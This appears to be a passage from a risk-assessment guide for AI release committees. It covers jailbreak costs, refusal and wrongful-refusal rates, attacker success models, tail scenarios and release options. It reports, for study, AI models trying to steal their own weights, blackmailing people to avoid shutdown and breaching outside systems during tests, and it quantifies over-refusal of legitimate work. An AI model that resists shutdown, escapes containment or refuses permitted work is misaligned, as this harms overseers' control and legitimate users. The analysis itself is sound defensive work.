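Monitoring works only if someone can see enough of the traffic. An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and some business customers have agreements that the developer will keep none of their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic opened a public test of a system that helps such customers find misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in their own cloud. The evidence file should therefore state what share of the expected traffic each layer covers.

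### What an attacker has to spend

The most direct measure of how much safeguards hinder attackers is the expert time and money needed to obtain help that the developer has forbidden. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the best-known figures. Its testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. For requests about biological misuse, finding one took an expert ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

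At an assumed $200 an hour, the 10 minutes of expert work would cost about $33 and the seven hours would cost $1,400. The higher cost would deter a novice with $500, but it would deter few criminal gangs. Skill is probably the larger obstacle, since AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

Jailbreak times for one kind of harm don't apply to another, so a committee worried about hacking can't rely on a figure from biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's testing, put the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The figures also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so attackers may need less expert time and more computing.

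As a rough guide to the computing involved, OpenAI reports that one part of its automated search for weaknesses in Astra used about 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. That comes to $300,000 at an assumed $1.50 an hour, and neither figure includes the models that carried out the attacks. OpenAI's testers could see the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, so an outsider would probably need more computing time. However, these figures are for a testing campaign, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

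Whether a jailbreak works on other requests can matter more than how hard it was to find. Suppose a project needs five pieces of forbidden help and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the attacker has to start again for every piece, the project takes an average of 50 attempts, 45 of which fail. With a universal jailbreak it takes about 14, because the attacker needs ten attempts for the first piece and one for each of the others. This leaves nine failed attempts that monitoring could detect instead of 45. OpenAI's approach to biology depends partly on this difference. The company is less worried about a single answer getting through because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

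Some jailbreaks also make a model less capable, so an attacker may get worse help than the model would give without safeguards. OpenAI checks for this by having the model attempt a hacking benchmark under each jailbreak. With Astra, previously reported jailbreaks produced no working exploit that met the benchmark's criteria. But a committee shouldn't assume that jailbreaks will reduce quality, because the universal jailbreaks in AISI's tests produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

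To measure the chance of detection, a developer can have testers pose as attackers without warning the staff who investigate accounts. The useful figure is the share of testers caught before they get meaningful help, because catching a real attacker after that may assist the police but can't take back what the attacker has learned.

The last measurement is the time it takes to close a gap in the safeguards. It should be counted from when someone first uses the gap, which may be long before anyone reports it. If 50 attackers a day use a shared jailbreak, leaving it open for two days allows 100 attacker-days of misuse, and leaving it open for two weeks allows 700. OpenAI has a round-the-clock response programme for new findings, but a committee should ask for the programme's actual detection and repair times.

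The Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for comparing jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it scores each jailbreak from zero to three on the capability it adds, the range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Added capability matters most, and a jailbreak scores zero on it if an attacker could do as well with existing tools, the same comparison as in the table of substitutes. The scale has no separate score for detection or repair time, and the forum advises against relying on the scale while the forum collects comments.

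### What Astra's refusal rate means

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own measurements.

OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to beat its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. The gap therefore probably overstates how much harder Astra would be to beat with an attack designed for it. This effect can be strong. Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in the same set, while Astra refused 97.3%, and OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent their performance on real traffic. As a partial check, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce Astra's training data.

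The other feature makes Astra's defenses look weaker than they are in use, because OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers that protect it in its products. Four private companies also tested the protected system for OpenAI. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, though this doesn't prove that none exists. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that gave help with developing exploits, and the company says it has added mitigations.

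Even a perfectly measured refusal rate would leave out how many times an attacker can try. If the model refuses a share $r$ of requests, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - r^{\,n}$$

An attacker who makes ten attempts has a 59% chance of at least one success at Astra's refusal rate and an over 99% chance at Sol's. OpenAI gives a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra's refusal rate, which corresponds to a chance of 71% down to 44%. To keep the chance below 5% over ten attempts, a model would have to refuse about 99.5% of requests. The improvement from Sol to Astra is still worth having, because an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average for one success against Astra, compared with two or three against Sol.

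Real attempts aren't independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 8.5% of jailbreaks always work on Astra and the rest never do. Someone who repeats one randomly chosen jailbreak ten times has an 8.5% chance of success, well below the 59% for ten independent attempts. But someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum succeeds every time. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their tenth attempt may be much better than their first.

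Bans reduce the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and each failure gets the account banned with probability $d$, the chance of a success before the ban is

$$\frac{s}{1-(1-s)(1-d)}$$

With $s$ at 8.5% and a hypothetical $d$ of 20%, an attacker with one account has a 32% chance of succeeding against Astra. Under the same enforcement, the attacker would have a 78% chance against Sol, usually succeeding before there was much activity for the company to detect. Refusals therefore make bans more effective. An attacker with five accounts would still have an 85% chance against Astra, so how hard it is to open new accounts also matters.

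A better test lets attackers adapt, with results reported for several limits on the number of attempts. OpenAI ran such a test with attackers that adjust their strategy over a conversation, and counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attempt allowed. The committee should ask for these results with the production safeguards on and a realistic limit on the number of accounts an attacker can use.

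### What legitimate users lose

Before the launch, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would create "more friction than we ultimately intend". They could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a user might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task that another company's software ran through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

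The basic measure is the wrongful refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system turns down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model responded safely to 99.78% of plainly harmful requests but refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The wrongful refusals occurred mainly in questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so a charity that helps trafficking victims might notice them even though the average user would hardly do so.

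The 99.78% isn't comparable with Astra's 91.5%, because OpenAI's prompts were deliberate attempts to get past the refusals. A high refusal score is also hard to interpret without the wrongful refusal rate. OpenAI notes that some of the high jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the Astra family, may reflect a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests.

An error rate per request can also understate how often safeguards disrupt legitimate users. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops one step in 1,000, and an agent needs 500 steps to finish a job. The chance of at least one interruption is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. Developers should therefore report the share of tasks interrupted by length of task, along with how many users could resume and how much work they lost.

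Vetting also delays legitimate users. A developer can let identified professionals use a model for tasks that it refuses to do for other users, but they have to apply and wait for approval. The file should give the typical wait, the wait for the slowest tenth of applications, and the share of genuine professionals turned away. A two-week wait may be tolerable for a university laboratory planning next year's research, but a hospital whose network is under attack can't wait that long.

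Passing vetting can help defenders a great deal. They often need a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that an attacker could exploit a flaw, to decide what to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard access and 92% with vetted access. Sol completed 5% and 90%, so most of the gap on this task existed before Astra. The gap affects defenders who haven't passed vetting. Small firms, independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software are likely to be among them, and may have the least time to apply.

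### Weighing one cost against the other

In biology, Astra did not improve at both handling unsafe requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI's summary of the launch claims that the model answers unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones, which may be true across all subjects. The table includes tests by SecureBio, which ran its own questions on a version of the model with safeguards.

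| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of cyber jailbreak prompts (OpenAI, model alone) | 59% | 91.5% |
| Refused, of biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of harmless biology requests (SecureBio) | 99% | 95.3% |
| Allowed, of harmless biology requests (OpenAI, model alone) | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The SecureBio figures allow a rough estimate of what each extra correct refusal costs legitimate users. Suppose the model should refuse one biology request in 1,000. Out of 100,000 requests, Sol would correctly refuse 66 and wrongly refuse about 1,000, while Astra would correctly refuse 83 and wrongly refuse about 4,700. Astra therefore makes about 220 more wrongful refusals for each extra correct one. If each wrongful refusal wastes ten minutes of a scientist's time, worth perhaps $15, each extra correct refusal costs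 about $3,300. That is well worth paying to stop a serious attempt to make a weapon, but not to stop a curious student.

The true ratio could be much lower, because the share of harmful requests is a made-up figure and the harmless questions in a safety test are probably harder to tell from dangerous ones than ordinary questions are. But harmful requests are rare, so even a small rise in the rate of wrongful refusals can affect far more people than the safeguard was meant to stop.

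Some safeguards hinder attackers while burdening legitimate users less than a stricter rule for everyone would. OpenAI has Astra refuse more borderline requests from accounts it considers risky, and keeps the ordinary rules for other customers. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic instead uses classifiers to detect cyber work and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, and legitimate users still get an answer, though a weaker one. Anthropic has also published a list of what these classifiers should and shouldn't block, so defenders can check beforehand whether a task is likely to be blocked.

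### Attackers who move to open weights

Good evidence supports part of the common objection that safeguards on hosted models only inconvenience honest people, since a determined attacker will use an open-weight model. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. They also trail closed systems by only four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

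The objection does set a limit on what safeguards can achieve. An attacker will use whichever option works best, so the most that safeguards can take away is the hosted model's advantage over the best substitute:

$$\text{reduction} = \max(u_a,\, p_a^{\text{sub}}) - \max(g_a,\, p_a^{\text{sub}})$$

Here $u_a$ is the attacker's chance of success with the hosted model unprotected, $g_a$ is the chance with its safeguards on, and $p_a^{\text{sub}}$ is the chance with the best substitute. The lone developer in the earlier example had an 18% chance with an open-weight model and a 24% chance with the new model. Suppose the 24% is the chance with safeguards on, and that it would be 40% without them. The safeguards then lower it by 16 percentage points. Stricter safeguards could lower it by another six, to 18%. Beyond that, the developer would switch to the open-weight model, and further refusals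 would burden only legitimate users.

Safeguards can still reduce risk substantially while the hosted model is ahead of the alternatives. AISI calls the delay that good safeguards provide an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. For hacking, defenders might have a few months to find and fix flaws.

Many attackers also won't switch to an open model, or won't do so easily. Those who can't run a large one themselves would have to use someone else's hosted copy, which may be unreliable or a police trap. Those who stay with a hosted model leave records of their attempts, and the risk of detection can deter people who would tolerate a delay. This argument is plausible, but the published figures support it only indirectly. They measure how long experts needed to get past safeguards and how often a model refused,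 but not how many people gave up.

Deterrence works best on amateurs and opportunists, and less well on the states and established gangs that defenders often face. In *The safety penalty*, a post from the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow down teams responding to live attacks, while their adversaries have no such limits. A 2026 ITmedia article reports that attackers have begun to provoke refusals on purpose. It describes malicious code, found by the security firm ESET, that was written to make defenders' AI scanners stop examining it.

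The balance between the burdens on attackers and legitimate users changes as open models improve. If the lone developer's chance of success with an open model rises from 18% to 35%, safeguards can lower the developer's overall chance by at most five percentage points, down from 22, while burdening defenders as much as before. The committee should therefore set a date for repeating both sets of measurements. If a safeguard no longer makes any attacker less likely to succeed or more likely to get caught, the case for keeping it is weak.

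## Rare outcomes with very large losses

Uplift trials, refusal rates and jailbreak times mostly measure typical outcomes, but most of a release's expected harm may come from a very rare one. Suppose a release has 100 equally likely outcomes, of which 99 cause $1 million of damage and one causes $10 billion. The median damage is $1 million, but the average is about $101 million, and 99% of that average comes from the $10 billion outcome.

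Measuring the usual outcomes more carefully wouldn't reveal the rare, expensive one. A committee that saw 50 outcomes picked at random would have about a 60% chance of missing it. If the committee did miss it, it would estimate the average loss at $1 million, a hundredth of the true figure.

Average test scores also don't show how serious each failure is. Suppose two models each fail 1% of their safety tests. All of the first model's failures would cost little to fix. Most of the second model's would too, but one in a hundred would help someone shut down a power grid. The two models get the same score. Averages are also a poor measure of risk when an attacker can choose among results. If one attack plan in 100 would work, the average plan is poor, but an attacker who can recognise the good one can ignore the other 99. The file should therefore describe the worst results one by one, next to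 the average.

### Heavy tails

Losses are heavy-tailed when very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss $L$ exceeds $x$ is

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for any $x$ above a minimum loss $x_0$. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, an event ten times larger is only about ten times rarer, so the huge events add about as much to the expected loss as the small ones do.

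*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) compares several ways of estimating how many people a deliberate epidemic would kill. Most give an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore depends on very large epidemics, which nobody has good data on. Forecasters, especially the subject experts, thought such epidemics far less likely than the historical record since 1600 implies.

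### Building a tail scenario

A tail scenario is an outcome of low probability and very large loss. A committee can build one in five steps.

1. Name the actor or the failure. "Terrorists misuse the model" is too vague to estimate, while "a criminal group steals the weights" tells people what to look for.
2. List the steps that must all occur before the loss does.
3. Estimate the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and give a range.
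4. State what would interrupt each step.
5. Record the largest credible loss, how it would come about and what limits it, such as the number of hospitals that run the same software.

The next table does this for theft of the weights of a hosted model. The figures are invented.

| Step | Low | High | What would interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves get into the systems that hold the weights this year | 1% | 5% | strict access controls |
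| They copy the weights out | 20% | 60% | limits and alarms on outgoing data |
| They get the model running without its safeguards | 70% | 95% | lack of hardware or skill |
| They carry out a large attack that they couldn't have managed otherwise | 5% | 20% | defenders who have already fixed the flaws |

The low figures multiply to 0.007% a year and the high figures to 0.57%, which is about 80 times as high. This range overstates the uncertainty if the four estimates are independent, since they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each estimate's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the combined 90% range is roughly 0.02% to 0.2%. If every such attack caused the largest credible loss, $20 billion, the expected loss would be about $4 million to $42 million a year. This is an upper bound, because most attacks would do less damage.

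*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a fuller version of this procedure. The researchers first estimated each step assuming no AI is used, then chose tests on which a strong result from a model should change the estimate. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change the risk. The researchers also generated estimates with language models, which one expert checked for implausible values. Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for every step many times and records the spread of the results.

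Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps as if they were independent can also make a catastrophe seem much less likely than it is, and the error can grow with the number of steps. Five steps with a 10% chance each give an overall chance of one in 100,000 if they are independent. But an attacker skilled enough to complete the first step might have an even chance at each of the others, which makes the overall chance about one in 160.

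The committee also needs to know what the release adds. If $q_s$ is the yearly probability of scenario $s$ and $L_s$ the average loss when it happens, the tail term in the formula for added harm is

$$T = \sum_s \left(q_s^{\text{release}} - q_s^{\text{no release}}\right) L_s$$

The file should show each outcome's probability and loss as well as their product. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected loss, but a committee might reasonably treat them differently.

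### Tampered weights, shared failures and unauthorised action

Every file should include three more scenarios. If the developer publishes the weights, theft matters little, and the danger is that a well-resourced group retrains the model within the budget assumed in the malicious fine-tuning test, then attacks many organisations at once. Only defenders can interrupt this, so the largest credible loss depends on how many organisations share a weakness and how fast they can fix it.

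Parts of this scenario have already happened with hosted models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. Later in the year, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran a spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. The extortion demands were far below the losses in a tail scenario, but nobody should now assign tiny probabilities to the early steps. It is less clear whether such a group would want to cause mass destruction, and whether one operation could reach enough victims to do so.

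Safeguards can also fail for many users at once, perhaps because a universal jailbreak spreads or a faulty update switches off a classifier. Suppose 1,000 attackers a month try to get past the safeguards. If each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, about ten succeed every month. If instead each month has a 1% chance of a fault that lets everyone through, the average is still ten, but most months have no successes and about one in a hundred has 1,000. The police and network defenders might cope with ten successful attackers in a month but be overwhelmed by 1,000. Testing one jailbreak at a time can't show which of these cases applies. The committee should ask which safeguards depend on the same software, staff or training data, and how quickly the developer could shut off access if they all failed.

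In the remaining scenario, which needs no attacker, an agent with tools and a network connection does something nobody authorised, escapes its containment, and causes damage before anyone stops it. Warning signs appeared in tests well before 2026. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which described the model trying to steal its own weights and to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. In 2026, agents under test reached real outside systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

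A committee can therefore no longer treat unauthorised action and failed containment as hypothetical. The main uncertainty is how much damage would follow. OpenAI hadn't released the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a decision not to release it would not have prevented the break-in. This scenario has a real probability even without a release, and a release raises that probability by putting more copies to work, with more tools and often with less supervision. Narrow permissions, monitoring that can stop an action before it takes effect, and a tested way to shut agents down would all interrupt the scenario.

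### What clean tests can rule out

Developers often support a low estimate by reporting that a failure never occurred in testing. Suppose an agent completes 300 tests without once leaving its authorised scope. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

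$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 tests, the bound is 0.994%, so the tests can't exclude a failure rate of 0.9%. If customers gave the agent 10 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 90,000 unauthorised actions a day. The developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

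Even these bounds hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a team runs ten tasks 30 times each, and failure depends mostly on the task, the team has closer to ten independent tests than 300, and the bound is about 26%. Attackers look for requests that make the system fail, so a low failure rate on a random sample is little evidence that the system will withstand them. An agent that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than it would in real use.

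Other industries require failure rates far below what direct testing could establish. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes, US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Showing this with 95% confidence from test flights alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years in the air. Engineers instead have to argue from the design, for example by showing that several separate parts would have to fail together.

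A developer can make a similar argument for an AI agent. If each of three barriers stops the agent in 300 out of 300 tests, the upper bound on the probability that all three fail is roughly one in a million, provided they fail independently. Independence is hard to establish when the same company built all three, and a capable agent might use one method to defeat them all. Counting near misses helps, because an agent will probably try a forbidden action many times before one causes damage. If it tries in 2% of tests and the barriers stop it every time, the file should report both the 2% and the fact that every attempt was stopped.

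### Estimates of AI-enabled epidemics

Tests can't measure very rare events, so researchers have tried to estimate them by judgement and modelling. Most of the published figures concern epidemics. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written soon after Claude Opus 4 launched in May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt considers open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that there would be around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation with these models than if such models existed only as hosted services with good safeguards. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

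Almost all of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He estimates that this chance rises by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, and reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33%, so either his stated probability is too low or his total is too high. He stresses that the estimate depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and that a few widely reported attacks could inspire imitators. He also guesses that filtering virology data out of the training set might cut the risk to a half or a third.

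For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top general forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various levels of ability. Righetti models a narrower danger, an epidemic started by an individual or a very small group, using six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

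| | Greenblatt | Forecasting Research Institute | Righetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | one person's judgement | median of an expert survey | model with simulation, then outside review |
| Event | a pandemic like COVID-19 | a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 | an epidemic that a lone attacker causes and that kills over 10,000 |
| Assumed ability | open weights that significantly help amateurs | AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make influenza virus, and helps write satisfactory attack plans |
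| Yearly probability | up by somewhat more than 0.1 points | from 0.3% to 1.5% | from 0.15% to 1.05% |
| Expected deaths a year | about 100,000 more | not given | from 2,000 to 14,000 |

The estimated increases in probability look fairly close, between about 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points. The estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Righetti checked his assumptions about deaths against the institute's survey, and the institute helped run his review. Greenblatt says he understands his figure to be similar to those of relevant experts.

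The ranges around the estimates are much wider than the gaps between them. Righetti's 90% range is 0.15% to 12.75% for the yearly probability with AI help, and about 1,200 to 305,000 for expected deaths. The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median probability of 0.6% and 8,000 expected deaths.

Righetti's headline numbers also seem to be medians of his simulated results, which understate the average when the results are heavily skewed toward large losses. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, as products of many factors often do, the averages are about four times higher, at around 8,000 deaths without AI help and 58,000 with it. AI help would then add about 50,000 deaths, or half of Greenblatt's figure, rather than the eighth calculated from the medians. A committee should always ask whether an "expected" loss is a mean or a median.

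Splitting the problem into parts lets a reader see where a result comes from. In Righetti's model, the number of people able to make the virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people have less training and he thinks they are less likely than specialists to try. The ability he assumes is well beyond what Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory with mid-2025 models, so his second column describes a possible future model.

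Surveys are quicker, but their answers to "what if" questions can be unreliable. Most of the institute's respondents expected AI to match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's answer about that scenario implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, the median was still 0.3%. The earlier respondents may have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would be more useful in a laboratory than o3 was.

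People also change their opinions only modestly in response to new evidence. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 people again after they had seen the disappointing laboratory results. Of these, 30 left their forecast of a large outbreak unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the group's forecast fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%. A developer controls only some of these measures, so a committee can't credit its own safeguards with the whole reduction.

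### Probabilities for cyberattacks

Jackson and colleagues propose a similar approach to cyber risk, without setting a single threshold or forecasting a catastrophe. They object that developers' thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous, however uncertain the measurement.

Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors joined by arrows, in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that point to it. When new evidence changes one probability, a program recalculates the others. They illustrate it with phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. In one experiment they cite, people clicked on 54% of messages that an automated AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% of traditional ones.

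Suppose testers think there is a 60% chance that a new model can write messages of the better kind. The expected click rate is

$$0.6 \times 54\% + 0.4 \times 12\% \approx 37\%$$

If a test shows that the model can write phishing messages, the expected click rate rises to 54%. In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms. If every mailbox had a filter that good, only about 1.5% of the messages would get through and be clicked. By this calculation, the spread of good filters matters more here than the model's writing, though attackers would adapt to the filters.

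The method has serious limits, most of which Jackson and colleagues list. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Networks often classify each step as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. Someone has to keep the network up to date, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check it against. Phishing is also a poor guide to rare, very large losses, because it is common and most cases cause modest losses. Still, a network can combine test results with expert opinion, and a committee can adjust one number and see whether the result changes.

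### Risk thresholds

Once a committee has estimated the probabilities of harm, it can compare them with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely harm of a given severity may be. Unlike a capability threshold, this limit applies to the harm itself. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 for each plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, operators have to reduce the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

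Regulators' limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Greenblatt's estimate of an extra 0.1% a year, for a pandemic that would kill millions, is a thousand times the loosest of these limits. If anything close to his estimate applied to a model, publishing its weights would break all of these regulators' rules.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (June 2024), nevertheless argues against letting such comparisons determine the decision. Estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable, they wrote, because there were few past incidents and researchers did not understand well why models fail. Risk thresholds also give a company a reason to produce low estimates. They recommended that developers use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on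 the capability thresholds. A high risk estimate could still trigger a report to the board or another round of tests.

The newer estimates support their caution. If a committee had set its limit at a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti's central estimate of 1.05% would exceed it and his reviewers' 0.6% would not, although the two are practically indistinguishable given their ranges. Setting the limit in advance is still worthwhile, for the same reason as recording a danger score before testing starts. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different steps of a scenario to different assessors, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate. Newman and colleagues go further and want independent bodies to help set the thresholds, with safety margins for uncertainty. They also want developers' response plans to include refusing a release.

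### Whether speculation can block any release

One objection to considering tail scenarios is that anyone can invent one bad enough to block any release. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, and nobody can run the tests that would rule it out. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that popular concerns about AI and biological weapons went beyond the scientific evidence. That assessment covered the models of 2024, but its call for better-grounded evidence still applies. Jackson and colleagues add that focusing on spectacular attacks can distract developers from ordinary ones that AI is already making easier.

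Speculative estimates of rare, very large losses can favour a release as easily as they can count against it. Greenblatt thinks open-weight models at the level he describes would help outside researchers make AI safer and alert society to its dangers, and that this probably outweighs the deaths they would cause. He therefore doesn't conclude that people worried about AI takeover should oppose such releases, though he acknowledges that the benefit is uncertain and wouldn't campaign for them. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, a release that caused 100,000 deaths would prevent as many as it caused if it reduced the expected deaths by one part in 16,000, an effect too small for anyone to measure.

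People make these assumptions whether or not they write them down, which is the best reply to the objection. A committee that approves a release without estimating the chance of theft has in effect assumed the chance is small enough to ignore. If the committee records the assumption in the file, others can check it. Readers can see the gap between Greenblatt's 0.1% and his 100,000 deaths only because he gave his inputs, and Righetti has put his model online so that readers can replace his numbers with their own.

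This reply works only if the committee is strict about which scenarios it counts. A scenario should affect the recommendation only if every step is supported by some evidence or a named expert's estimate, and if the file records what finding would change each number. The committee can list the other scenarios and revisit them when new evidence appears. This rule would exclude the invented one-in-a-million chance of human extinction but include unauthorised action by an agent.

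For a scenario that passes, the committee can work out what probability would change its decision. In the example of stolen weights, suppose better security would cost $30 million, including the cost of a delayed launch, and would remove nearly all the risk for a year. With a loss of $20 billion, the work pays for itself if the yearly probability is above 0.15%. The estimated range of 0.02% to 0.2% includes that figure, so before deciding, the committee should try to narrow the estimate for the least certain step, which is the break-in. The developer could hire security testers to attempt one.

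## Which form of release each finding supports

Forms of release differ most in what the developer can still do if the evidence turns out to be wrong. As Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it can't take back weights it has published.

### Seven release levers

A release lever is a choice about release that the committee can make. The table orders seven of them from most to least reversible.

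| Release lever | What the developer can still change afterwards | Evidence the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No release | nearly everything; it can even delete the weights | the danger of running the model at all, and the chance of theft while the weights exist |
| Internal use only | who uses the model, and with what tools and permissions | tests of containment and of unauthorised action |
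| A few outside testers | each tester's access, but not what testers have learned | the testers' identity and security, and which questions only they can answer |
| Vetted users | individual accounts and permitted tasks | value to defenders, uplift to attackers, and how often vetting admits the wrong people |
| General hosted access | safeguards, bans and the model's availability, but not answers it has already given | jailbreak tests with all safeguards on, and the burden on legitimate users |
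| Hosted fine-tuning | checks on customers' data, and any tuned model on its own servers | malicious fine-tuning through the customer interface |
| Open weights | its advice to users, and its next model | malicious fine-tuning with a serious budget, substitutes tuned equally well, and tail scenarios |

The least public release options aren't necessarily the safest, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI has since deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the break-in. Deactivating the model prevented it from repeating the break-in but couldn't undo the one that had already happened.

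A model used inside the company may also have access that no customer would get, and could use it to tamper with the company's systems or alter the results of safety research. Anthropic considered this danger for Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff use heavily for coding and generating data. The committee therefore needs evidence about unauthorised action before employees start using a model, which may be months before launch.

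A developer that releases open weights quickly loses control of the model. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* lists 410,074 downloads in one month, three fine-tuned versions by other people and 37 compressed ones.

### Delay and withheld features

The committee can use any of the seven levers and also delay the release or withhold a single feature, such as web browsing or help with developing exploits. Withholding a feature works only while the developer runs the model, because anyone with the weights can add the feature back.

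Delaying a release costs the developer sales and keeps the model from legitimate users, so a delay should serve a purpose, such as giving the committee time to learn more, the developer time to strengthen its safeguards, or defenders time to prepare.

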